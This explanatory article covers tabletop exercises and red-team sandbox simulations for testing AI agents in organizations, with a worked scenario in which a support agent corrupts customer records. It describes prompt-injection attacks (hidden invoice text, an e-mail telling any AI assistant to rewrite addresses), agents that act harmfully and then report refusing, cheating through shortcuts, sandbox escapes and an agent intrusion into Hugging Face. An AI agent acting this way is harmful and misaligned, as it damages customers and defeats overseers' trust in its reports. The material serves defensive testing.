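# Tabletop exercises and red-team simulations for finding failures of AI agents in organizations

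## What tabletop exercises, red-team simulations and agent failures are

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people say what they would do in an unfolding scenario, usually an emergency, without actually doing it. A red-team simulation is a test in which people or AI systems attack or stress a running system in a test environment. Organizations have long used both to prepare for cyberattacks and other crises. They now also use them to test AI agents, which are systems in which an AI model uses tools to carry out tasks with little human supervision.

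In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) use "test" for systems and their components, and "exercise" for plans and the people who must carry them out. They acknowledge that many people use the words interchangeably. A test has a measurable result, such as whether a chain of emergency phone calls finishes within a set time. An exercise checks whether a plan still makes sense when the people with roles in it try to follow it. By that usage, a red-team simulation is a test, and running one does not exercise the people who must carry out an organization's plans.

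### Discussion-based and operations-based exercises

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides exercises into two types in its doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Discussion-based exercises are seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games. Operations-based exercises are drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, and in all of them people respond to a simulated event in real time, using their real procedures, tools and communication channels.

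A seminar is close to a lecture. A workshop produces something, such as a new operating procedure. A game has rules, often opposing teams, and consequences in the game for players' decisions. A drill tests a single function in a single organization, such as an evacuation. In a functional exercise, managers and their staff run a response under realistic conditions, usually without deploying resources such as ambulances or spare servers. A full-scale exercise also deploys those resources. The commitment required increases in this order, from seminars to full-scale exercises, according to FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*.

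In the simplest tabletop exercise in FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays fixed. A facilitator describes the emergency up to the present moment and gives the group a list of problems to discuss. In a more advanced exercise, the facilitator releases injects, which are pieces of new information, such as an e-mail, a simulated phone call or a news article, that change the situation and force a decision. Most cyber exercises take this form. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers, eight of which gave enough detail to establish the format. Seven of those eight described a series of injects that the players did not know beforehand.

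Grance and colleagues say exercises usually last two to eight hours. They advise a short scenario because players tend to pick a long one apart instead of working toward the objectives. Vykopal and colleagues describe exercises that deliberately swamp players with messages to imitate the stress of an emergency. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes a calmer format that compresses time so that a group can cover several aspects of preparedness in one sitting.

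Skryabina and colleagues describe two exercises in Manchester, England, that illustrate the difference between the families. The exercises took place a week apart in March 2017 and concerned the same new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, 108 healthcare responders, mainly tactical and strategic commanders, discussed a scenario with around 400 casualties. This could show whether the commanders understood the plan. Exercise Socrates was operations-based and could show whether people could carry out the plan at the speed of an emergency. Ambulance services assigned 187 simulated casualties to hospitals in real time and sent patient information ahead, which the hospitals used to practice triage and care planning.

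### Roles and the exercise cycle

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads a discussion among the players, the people who respond to the scenario, and a data collector writes down what happens. Grance and colleagues advise organizations to run separate exercises for senior and operational staff first, because their responsibilities differ, and then a joint one to see whether the two groups can coordinate.

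Larger exercises need a control cell, the staff who run the event, release injects and play absent parties. In State of Oregon exercises, controllers set the pace, supervise everyone's safety and may prompt a player if the exercise would otherwise stall. In a template from Montana DES, the state's disaster and emergency office, some control staff are simulators, who play people such as reporters or next of kin according to a list of planned events. Evaluators observe and take notes. When a tabletop exercise concerns an AI agent, the agent is normally one of the absent parties, so the players learn what it has done only from injects that somebody wrote.

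Each exercise is part of a longer cycle of planning and review. Grance and colleagues allow at least a month to plan a simple tabletop exercise and at least three for a complex one. The planners choose the objectives and write the evaluation criteria before play, so that the data collector knows what to look for. Right after play, the facilitator holds a debrief, or hotwash, and asks the players what they did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need changing. The organizers then write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what to fix.

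Under FEMA's doctrine, that report is paired with an improvement plan, and the organization should track each correction until it is complete. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* and likewise concluded that organizers should build steps toward improvement into the exercise. Under the doctrine, facilitators also remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", presumably because people who expect blame will keep quiet about flaws in a plan.

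### Where the methods came from

Tabletop exercises and red-team simulations descend from military war games. In the 1820s Prussian officers played Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game in which blue pieces represented their own army, whose soldiers mostly wore blue, and red pieces the enemy. The CyberWire traces the terms "red team" and "blue team" to those pieces. According to WTOP (2026), the US military appointed "enemy" teams during the Cold War to challenge its strategies and defenses, and the practice later spread to cybersecurity and AI safety.

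In emergency management, FEMA formalized the use of facilitators, event lists and after-action reports. Locked Shields and Cyber Europe, two large cyber exercises that have both run since 2010, combine discussion with hands-on technical work. A NATO cyber defense center in Tallinn organizes Locked Shields, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency runs Cyber Europe. Vykopal and colleagues explain that in both exercises, some teams work on an emulated computer network while others handle decisions, procedures and communication.

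A red team adds an opponent. By NIST's definition, as WTOP paraphrases it, the members of a red team have permission to attack an organization's systems the way a real adversary might. While a facilitator works from prepared injects, a red team can choose its next move after seeing whether the last one worked. Security red teams may test a company's live network, but a red-team simulation of AI agents takes place in a sandbox, a test environment that its builders intend to keep separate from real systems.

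### What an AI agent in an organization consists of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an agent. The first is the model, generally a language model, which interprets the task and plans the steps. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier interactions or outside sources. Tools let the agent change things, for example by writing to a database, controlling a device or making a payment. Protocols standardize how the agent exchanges messages with tools and other agents. The remaining parts are controls, such as access restrictions and mandatory human approvals, and logs of what the agent did.

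An agent also needs credentials, the keys or tokens that prove its identity to other systems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places much of an agent's autonomy in the harness, the software around the model. The model selects an action, and the harness turns that selection into a command another system can read, manages the credentials and determines whether the command runs. A model that does well on a benchmark can therefore still be a hazard in a particular office if someone there gave it far more access than the job required.

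IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that may read every file in the company but must follow a fixed procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy.

Many deployments contain several agents. They may work in sequence, each passing its output to the next, or under a supervising agent that calls on specialists, or side by side, handing tasks to each other as needed. Some can create more agents for subtasks without being asked.

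Then there are the people who own, configure and supervise the agent. Supervision ranges from approving every action to auditing a record afterwards, and one organization may use several levels at once. Dayos, a Singapore software company whose case IMDA includes, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The agent resolves password resets and other easily reversible requests without an engineer. These make up about 60% of the total, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

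### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a wholesaler of medical supplies uses an agent to reorder stock. The agent mistakes cartons for boxes and orders fifty times as many gloves as the company needs. This is a single agent's error, because nobody tricked the agent and no other system contributed. Such errors can also come from following a goal too literally. For example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. This example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

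Now suppose a fraudster sends the wholesaler an invoice with a message for AI agents, written in white text on a white background, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent updates the record and pays the fraudster. This is manipulation by an outsider through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The attack is hard to spot afterwards because the agent acted under its own trusted identity, which makes the logs look legitimate.

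A coordination failure is a harm or delay that occurs because people or teams lack a shared understanding of the situation, clear authority or a working way to communicate. For example, on a Friday evening a warehouse clerk notices the absurd glove order and sees that more are going out. She tells the IT desk, whose staff believe that only the purchasing manager may switch the agent off. The purchasing manager assumes IT has already done it. The orders continue until Monday, although the original error would have cost very little if someone had acted on Friday.

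An emergent failure is a harmful outcome that arises from interactions among agents, people and systems, and that none of them would produce alone. The wholesaler adds a second agent to set prices. This agent cuts the price of gloves whenever a large delivery is due, and the stock agent orders more whenever sales rise. The lower price increases sales, so the stock agent places larger orders, which lead to further price cuts, until the company is selling at a loss. Each agent followed its instructions, and each had passed its tests. IMDA warns that several agents together can behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing them individually.

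A real event can fit more than one category. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small flaw in how agents hand tasks to one another overloads the system. Some agents start producing false outputs, which others accept as true, and one of them then selects a malicious tool that spreads bad instructions to the rest. An investigator could reasonably place this failure in three of the four categories.

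### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published official definitions and ten voluntary practices in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most documents use "AI".

They define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers those, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposes to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organization. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented "a reasonably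 foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, or if somebody has deliberately built a backdoor into its model, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The wholesaler's payment to the fraudster is therefore a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, rather than a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone directing it to.

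Some failures with no attacker also fall outside the definition of a control incident. The glove order counts only if it is significant and breaches a limit that the operator set, such as a spending cap. The muddle on Friday evening does not count because it is not an agent's action, although it determines how much damage the agent does. The price spiral is harder to classify. Both agents did what their instructions required, so it would qualify only if the company's rules implicitly forbid selling at a loss. Counting control incidents will therefore miss many failures that an organization has reason to look for.

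### Three views on how to find agent failures

One view is that organizations should start by gathering the people who would have to notice a failure, decide what to do and act, and taking them through a scenario in a tabletop exercise. Another is that organizations can learn what agents will do only by running them, so they should put agents to work in simulated workplaces and have red teams stress them there. A third group doubts that rehearsals or tests will catch enough, and would limit the damage an agent can do, monitor it in live use, and study the causes of incidents and near-misses. These views differ mostly in emphasis, and the October 2026 practices include something from each.

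The choice between tabletop exercises and red-team simulations depends largely on what exercises reveal about coordination and whether organizations that hold them respond better to real events. It also depends on whether a test can show a failure nobody planned for, given that somebody has to write the scenario or build the sandbox, and whether agents behave in deployment as they do in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested, makes this last question harder to answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation.

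## The case for rehearsing people with tabletop exercises

When an agent goes wrong, the harm depends partly on how long people let it continue. Someone has to notice the problem, know who may stop the agent, be able to stop it, and tell the customers or other companies it has affected. At the wholesaler, the glove orders ran all weekend because nobody was sure who could switch the agent off. Supporters of tabletop exercises think that most organizations have similar gaps, and that people can find many of them by talking through a scenario for an hour or two, without building a sandbox. The lessons also stay useful when the company changes models, since confusion about who may stop the agent doesn't depend on the model.

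If an agent makes 40 wrong edits a minute to customer records and nobody stops it for 35 minutes, it will make 1,400 wrong edits. An employee who needs three minutes to check and reverse each one would take 70 hours to repair the records. A better model might make the fault rarer or slower, but how long it takes to stop the agent depends largely on the organization.

The rate of forty a minute is invented, and it is fast. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators reconstructed around 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days (Lorica, 2026, *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*). That averages just under three a minute, so a 35-minute delay would allow about 95 more actions. At this pace, an organization loses less by arguing for half an hour than by noticing nothing for a day.

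### Who recommends rehearsal

The most official support comes from the October 2026 practices of NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies group them into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the preparation is technical. The agencies advise organizations to give agents only the access they need, write a policy for responding to defined scenarios, build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them.

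The agencies want organizations to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident or a near-miss and how to score its severity. They also recommend "drills and simulations" that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, and a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. Organizations should monitor agents and secure the monitors, keep evidence, shut down undesired activity, and check containment before restarting an agent. The agencies also want them to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. An exercise can take players through nearly all of these steps in order.

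The agencies' wording does not single out tabletop exercises. FEMA classifies drills as operations-based, so the agencies seem to want people to practice some of these steps for real as well as discuss them. They also ask for infrastructure that enforces the control policy automatically. If software can cut off a misbehaving agent in a second, the argument from delay is weaker, but people still have to handle the cases the software misses, decide when to restart the agent and speak to those it harmed.

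CISA runs the national exercise Cyber Storm and has held tabletop exercises on AI incidents. In December it urged faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, tighter access controls and advance authorization, as Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Advance authorization means deciding before an incident who may act. A facilitator can check this in a few minutes by asking the people concerned who that is and seeing whether they give the same name.

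More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society helped set the priorities in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues. They ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, behind a security resource hub and red-teaming specifications, but did not place response playbooks among the ten most important priorities. A playbook is only a written plan, so the ranking supports tabletop exercises only to the extent that they are a cheap way to find out whether a plan works. Four of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security or oversight services. They list the red-teaming specifications, but not the playbooks, among the recommendations close to their companies' business.

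*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) suggests that STPA, a safety engineering method long used in aviation and other hazardous industries, could help AI companies prepare for incidents. The method gives planners a systematic way to decide what a tabletop exercise should be about, which they often lack.

### Choosing an objective and the people

The most useful practical advice comes from public health. In *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007) describe 31 exercises that they and their partners ran with state and local health departments in 13 US states between 2003 and 2006. The scenarios were outbreaks of diseases such as smallpox, plague and pandemic flu. The discussions exposed basic gaps. Participants often disagreed about whether the local department, the state or the hospital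 should collect laboratory samples, and in a few places police officers were surprised to learn that transporting them was their job.

Dausey and colleagues came to think that planners must choose whether an exercise is mainly for training staff, building relationships or evaluating a department, because the choice determines how the facilitator should behave. They had first assumed that one exercise could do all three at once. If the players propose a bad response during training, the facilitator should pause and help them think again, but the same help would spoil the result of an evaluation. When the purpose is to build relationships, pointing out a mistake could embarrass someone in front of people from other agencies. An organization that wants to find gaps in its response to an agent is running an evaluation, so its facilitator should let the players struggle.

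The objective should also be measurable. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, tells planners to specify what they want to achieve, who is responsible for it and how they will know whether those people succeeded. "Improve our readiness for AI incidents" would meet none of these requirements. A sample objective in the methodology is to test whether a response team can detect and contain a phishing campaign within two hours.

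Dausey and colleagues advise planners to agree on a few issue areas first and then write a scenario that forces players to deal with them, rather than start with a dramatic story. For a pandemic exercise, they and local officials settled on disease surveillance, hospital capacity, antiviral drugs and measures such as closing schools, and built the outbreak around them. Zacharis and colleagues likewise recommend two or three critical processes per exercise, and warn that leaving out key vendors produces false confidence. So if a company's agent runs on somebody else's model, someone should at least play the model's supplier.

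The players should be the people who would respond to a real incident, with the same authority they have at work. They should include both managers and engineers, because a manager can order staff to stop an agent, but only the engineer who looks after its credentials can say whether staff can carry out the order. ENISA's guide suggests tabletop exercises mainly for decision-makers and managers, and operations-based exercises for response teams, but that division would work badly for incidents involving AI agents.

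However, Dausey et al. point out that people may be less willing to take risks or make mistakes in front of certain colleagues, which is a reason to keep the group small. They tried bringing in some participants, notably police, partway through, but feedback was generally critical because participants felt they lost chances to learn and to work as a team. Another option is to split players into groups with similar levels of responsibility and bring everyone together at the end.

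### Hazard analysis as a source of scenarios

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more orderly way to begin a scenario than writing from imagination, which tends to lead planners to whatever has been in the news. The analyst first lists the losses that the organization cannot accept and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. The analyst then maps which people, teams and software control what, and asks how each control action, such as an order to shut something down, could become unsafe. Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which are the causes that could lead to each unsafe action.

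The analyst considers four ways each control action could go wrong: nobody takes it, taking it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Mylius worked through an example in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness to run research experiments, and the agent might leak the company's code. One control action is for the developers responsible for safeguards to shut the agent down. They might fail to do so during a leak, shut it down when there is no leak, delay after an attempted leak, or keep it off long after they have dealt with the problem.

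Each of these could become an exercise with little change. At this stage of the analysis, Mylius does not ask why the developers would be slow to respond to a leak or whether the company has a safeguard against the delay. A planner can explore both questions by giving the developers signs of a leak and timing what they do. Mylius also lists a human auditor who reports that a malicious piece of work is trustworthy. As an inject, this becomes a message from a colleague who has checked the agent's output and found nothing wrong, and players have to decide how much weight to give it.

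The method doesn't have to take much time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, analyzed the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The service was ordinary software, and five months is a long time to prepare for a two-hour meeting, but a planner who analyzes only the action of stopping the agent could probably get a usable scenario in an afternoon.

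### From injects to fixes

After choosing the scenario, the planner breaks it into injects and puts them in a timed list. Zacharis and colleagues recommend writing the expected action next to each inject and having observers look for it. For example, if an inject describes a suspicious e-mail, the expected action is for a player to report it to the security team. The observer records how long this takes and whether the report correctly identifies the sender and the malicious link.

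Every inject should lead to a decision. Dausey and colleagues found that players could otherwise leave wondering what they had accomplished. They favor concrete questions with a time limit, such as "Should schools be closed at this point?" ENISA adds that the right choice should not be obvious and that too many injects can paralyze the players. Even a small error, such as an outdated name for a hospital, could take people out of their roles in the public-health exercises.

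Planners also have to prepare for players who don't do what the scenario expects. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) draw on 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates. They found that designers naturally think about what happens next in the story but struggle to specify what should trigger it. If an inject is supposed to arrive once somebody orders a shutdown, the designer needs to know what happens when nobody gives the order.

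Planners need observers who are not also players. ENISA considers expert observers mandatory and wants them to check the scenario for realism beforehand. For an agent exercise, one observer should know the agent's software well enough to tell when a confident answer is wrong. Judging the results is harder. Dausey and colleagues had no agreed standard for measuring health departments' performance, so they used checklists in some exercises. The time players take is easier to compare, but only if the organization repeats the exercise.

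The debrief should produce a plan for fixing the most important problems, a step planners easily neglect. Dausey and colleagues noticed that health departments kept identifying gaps that earlier exercises or real emergencies had already exposed. The departments lacked the time to fix them or did not know how. The team therefore began ending each exercise by having the department rank its problems and draft a plan for no more than three.

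All this takes longer than the meeting itself. ENISA's guide allows four to eight weeks to plan a tabletop exercise and more than 32 weeks for a large operational one. Elsewhere, the same guide advises starting at least six months ahead for any exercise, and it gives a formula for the planning time in months:

6 + (days of play × complexity × stakeholder groups) ÷ planners' experience

Complexity, the number of groups and experience each range from 1 to 5, and the minimum length is half a day. For a simple half-day exercise with a complexity of 2, one group and novice planners, the formula gives 6 + (0.5 × 2 × 1) ÷ 1, or seven months. ENISA had mainly national and sector-wide exercises in mind, which may explain the long estimate. A company that rehearses the failure of one agent can reasonably allow weeks for planning. That is still much less work than a full-scale exercise, but an organization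 with dozens of agents could not rehearse each of them separately.

### A two-hour exercise on a support agent

Planners can already find scenarios of this kind. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a support agent at a fictional hotel booking software company changes 19 customers' records overnight. Players first suspect that a customer's message tricked the agent. They then learn that the supplier has just updated the model, and later that somebody used the agent's credential from an unfamiliar address before the message arrived. Synergetic Solutions, a consultancy, offers to run such exercises for clients, but its scenario is a good model because players have to act before they know the cause.

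In this invented example, a medical-supplies wholesaler has a support agent that reads customers' e-mails and corrects their records, including delivery addresses. One morning at 09:00, it starts making 40 wrong edits a minute. The exercise's only objective is to find out whether staff can stop the edits within ten minutes of the first complaint and, if they can't, what delays them.

The players are the support lead, the engineer who maintains the agent, the operations director, the privacy officer and two people from sales. A facilitator from another department runs the session. A data collector keeps the clock, another engineer observes, and one simulator plays customers and the model's supplier over the phone. The briefing takes 10 minutes. The scenario runs in real time for 40 minutes, then skips ahead for a final 25 minutes. The group spends 30 minutes on the debrief, then 15 minutes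 assigning fixes.

| Scenario time | What the players learn | Decision it forces | What the data collector times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:06 | A clinic phones the sales line. Its delivery address is now in another town, and the record shows that the support agent changed it. | Is this one bad record or an incident, and who is in charge? | From the call until the players name an incident lead |
| 09:14, or sooner if a player asks for the change log | The agent is making 40 edits a minute to the records of customers who never wrote in. Sixty genuine requests are waiting for it. | Should the company stop the agent and make those customers wait, and who can order that? | From the news until a named person gives a clear order |
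| 09:20 | The supplier updated the model overnight. An e-mail from 08:58 tells any AI assistant to match all addresses to an attached list. Somebody used the agent's credential at 03:10 from an unknown internet address. | Is the agent broken, manipulated or hijacked, and what should the team do before it knows? | Until the team chooses a step that works in all three cases |
| When somebody orders a stop, or 09:30 at the latest | The facilitator asks the engineer to save the logs, revoke a test copy of the credential and show that the next edit fails. | Which credential is it, and what must the team save first? | From the request until the system refuses an edit |
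| 11:00 | Ninety affected customers have deliveries leaving at noon. A care home asks whether a stranger has seen its data. | Should the vans wait, and what can staff tell customers while the cause is unknown? | From the question until staff phone the first affected customer, played by the simulator |

The inject at 09:20 deliberately leaves the cause of the edits unclear. If the new model is broken, pausing the agent stops them. If the e-mail manipulated the agent, pausing also works, but the edits will resume when somebody restarts the agent with that e-mail still in its inbox. If an intruder has the credential, pausing may not stop the edits, because they may be coming from another computer under the agent's name. Revoking the credential stops the edits in all three cases, so players don't need to know the cause before they act, and spending ten minutes debating it allows 400 more edits.

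They will need the answer later, because it determines whether the company has had a control incident or a cybersecurity incident, and whom it may have to tell. So the team should think about evidence before it cuts anything off. Synergetic Solutions poses the same dilemma by asking players what they would capture before revoking a credential that might lead them to a culprit. In the wholesaler's case, taking one minute to copy the logs allows 40 more edits, which is probably acceptable, but taking twenty minutes would not be.

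At the next inject, the engineer has to prove that revoking the agent's credential stops it. The planners prepare a copy of the credential in a test system, because revoking the live one would close the real support desk. The engineer may lack permission to revoke it, or may find that the stock agent uses the same credential and would stop too. Neither problem is likely to come up if the engineer only has to say "I'd revoke it".

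The facilitator can also have the operations director leave the room for 15 minutes after the first phone call and stay unreachable. This change requires no writing. If the others believe that only the director may stop the agent, they will have to find out what their procedures allow.

Suppose the agent runs for 35 minutes before the team stops it. The clinic calls six minutes after the edits begin. The players need eight minutes to realize that the problem affects more than one record, 12 to agree on who can stop the agent, and nine to revoke the credential. By then the agent has made 1,400 wrong edits, 480 of them while the players were deciding who had the authority to stop it. A written rule that the engineer on duty may suspend the agent without asking could cut those 12 minutes to one, which would reduce the total to 960 wrong edits without any new software.

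In the debrief, the players choose two fixes. The operations director will sign the new rule by Friday. The engineer will write down how to revoke the credential, and within a month the observer will ask for another demonstration without warning and expect it to take under three minutes. The players also think their draft message to customers was poor, but they leave that for the next exercise because a short list with names and dates is more likely to get done.

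### Whether people only describe what they would do

Response times in a tabletop exercise are likely to be too short, because players describe their actions instead of carrying them out. A player can say "I'd call the supplier and shut it down" in four seconds, when the actual call might take half an hour and reach a recorded message. People also know that they are in an exercise. The engineer is sitting across the table, and nobody is asleep, on a train or busy. An organization should therefore treat these times as a best case.

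Skeptical questions reduce the problem. In the exercises that Dausey and colleagues ran, most health departments could describe a plan for coping with a surge of patients, but most of these plans failed under "even a modest amount of scrutiny". Discussion exposed one gap without a physical drill, when a participant explained that they had pop-up tents and beds but no "pop-up people to staff them".

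Planners can also have players actually perform small tasks. In some of the exercises that Vykopal and colleagues ran, trainees wrote messages in a simulated e-mail program and blocked traffic on a simulated firewall. The software recorded when each team reached certain milestones, so instructors could see what trainees had done and in what order. The teams were students working in fictional organizations, so the results don't show how a company's own staff would do with their own tools. An inject that requires the engineer to revoke a copy of the actual credential comes closer to testing that, and it adds part of a drill to the exercise.

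A tabletop exercise begins when the facilitator tells the players that something is wrong, so it cannot measure how long they would have taken to notice. Noticing could account for most of the delay. In the scenario from Synergetic Solutions, the agent makes 214 changes between 02:40 and 03:55, and the first complaint arrives at 08:15, so even perfect decisions after the complaint would not have prevented any of the changes. The facilitator can ask which alert should have gone off and have someone look for it on the monitoring screen, but to learn whether the alert works, the organization has to trigger it in a running system.

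The objection therefore defeats any claim that a tabletop exercise measures readiness, but it is weaker against the claim that discussion exposes gaps with little effort. If three participants each name a different colleague as the person who can stop the agent, the organization has a problem, even if the exercise is unrealistic. The design of an exercise cannot show whether organizations that find such problems respond better to real events.

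### The organizations an agent breaks into

Another criticism concerns whom the official guidance is for. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism deserves an answer even though Parnes is an executive at a security vendor, and such companies stand to gain when possible victims worry about their defenses.

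NIST and its partners call for a reporting channel and for coordination with affected parties. But they wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents over long tasks, and added that the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy them. If a company that had nothing to do with the agent finds it inside its own network, the guidance treats that company as somebody for the operator to contact. Parnes is right that such a company needs more. CISA's call for faster containment partly fills this gap, since Eddy describes it as guidance for defenders in government and critical infrastructure.

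The gap is also a reason to hold exercises at organizations that receive an agent's output. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends its altered addresses straight to a courier company. The courier's staff see thousands of changes arriving from a trusted customer's account. They cannot stop the agent and may not know it exists. They must decide whether to block the account, which would also delay genuine deliveries to clinics, and whom to call at the wholesaler at nine in the morning. An exercise written only for the wholesaler would probably not cover these decisions.

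The two companies could play the scenario together. The courier's staff would phone the number the wholesaler gives out for reporting problems, and the data collector would time how long the message takes to reach someone who can stop the agent. This would test the reporting channel that the agencies recommend from the side of the people who have to use it. But the two companies would need to know each other beforehand. Hugging Face could hardly have known to plan a joint exercise with OpenAI about its test agents, so a company in its position has to rehearse for an intruder whose owner it cannot identify. Its players would practice cutting off access, saving evidence and working out whom to ask for help.

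## The case for testing real agents in simulated organizations

In the wholesaler's exercise, the planner decided that the support agent would make 40 wrong edits a minute, and the players had to accept that. Nobody had run the agent to see whether an instruction in an e-mail would make it rewrite addresses at all. Supporters of red-team simulations consider this a serious weakness of tabletop exercises. People can describe their own procedures reasonably well, but they can only guess what an agent would do, and everything they rehearse depends on that guess. An organization has to run the agent with its tools and data, put it under pressure and record what it does to get evidence instead.

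A manager who tests an agent only by asking it to do something harmful can come to a tabletop exercise with false confidence, because an agent may refuse a request in one form and carry it out in another. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software in copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. When the researchers typed in a harmful goal directly, almost every agent refused. When they hid harmful goals in material that the agents used for innocent tasks, the agents carried them out in 18% to 56% of cases, depending on the combination.

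Testers can also restart a simulation, which doesn't work as well with human players because they remember the scenario's twist. Testers can reset an agent's memory and give it the same morning's e-mails a hundred times, then a hundred more after engineers change its permissions, to see whether the change helped.

### Building a simulated workplace

To test its support agent, the wholesaler's engineers would first build stand-ins for the mailbox, customer database and order system the agent uses. The stand-ins have to accept the same commands as the originals and answer in the same format, or the agent would be doing a different job. DTap has more than 50 such environments, with working databases and screens, and their tools match the real ones in name, description and format. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicker method, in which a language model writes each service's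 replies based on what has happened in the service so far. This made it possible to imitate 30 services with 914 tools, but the model may invent replies the real services would never give.

Next, the engineers fill the stand-ins with made-up customers and e-mails and save a snapshot, which they restore before every run. Otherwise the second run would start with the damage from the first. They also have to keep the sandbox closed, since agents have escaped from some sandboxes.

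The agent then gets a task with a built-in hazard, such as processing the morning's address changes when one of them may be part of an attack. In an indirect attack, an outsider uses prompt injection while the agent works for an honest user. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. Some tests have no attacker, and the hazard comes from the task itself, for example when the permitted method is slow and a forbidden shortcut is easy.

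Before the first run, the testers write a rule for what counts as harm. For the wholesaler, the rule could be that no customer's address may change unless that customer asked for it. A vaguer rule, such as "the agent should act responsibly", would leave the testers arguing over whether each result counted as harm.

A judge then applies the rule to each run. Where possible, the judge should be a program that inspects the services after the run. In this example, it would compare the customer database with the snapshot and the genuine requests. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for this check. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, so anyone who read only the last message would have recorded a refusal.

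Other harms are harder for a program to recognize. Whether an e-mail to a client gave away too much is a matter of interpretation, so testers often leave that judgment to people or language models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both can be unreliable, and instead builds shortcuts into its tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a language model read the record of each run for signs of cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

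The choice of judge can greatly change the results. Jung and colleagues counted a run as harmful only if two language models both classified it as harmful. If they had required only one of the two, the rates would have been 15 to 30 percentage points higher, a difference about as large as the 24-point gap between the best and worst agents in their test.

Finally, testers should repeat each scenario, because an agent does not behave identically every time. If it does harm in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in n independent runs is

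1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 2% chance of failing on each run, five runs give about a 10% chance of seeing the failure, and it takes 149 runs to reach 95%. An agent that met the same situation 200 times a day at work would fail about four times a day, so a few clean runs are weak evidence that a busy agent is reliable.

### What the success rates measure

For tests with an attacker, the usual measure is the attack success rate:

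attack success rate = attacks that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ attacks attempted

Jung and colleagues use the harmful path rate, where a path is the series of tool calls that leads to the outcome:

harmful path rate = scenarios that end in confirmed harm ÷ scenarios the testers generated

A scenario counts toward the harmful path rate only if the user's requests were innocent and the user neither asked for the harm nor authorized it. So an attack success rate of 20% means that one attack in five worked, while a harmful path rate of 20% means that one in five innocent jobs ended in harm. Because the testers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, neither rate measures how often an organization's agent will do harm on an ordinary day.

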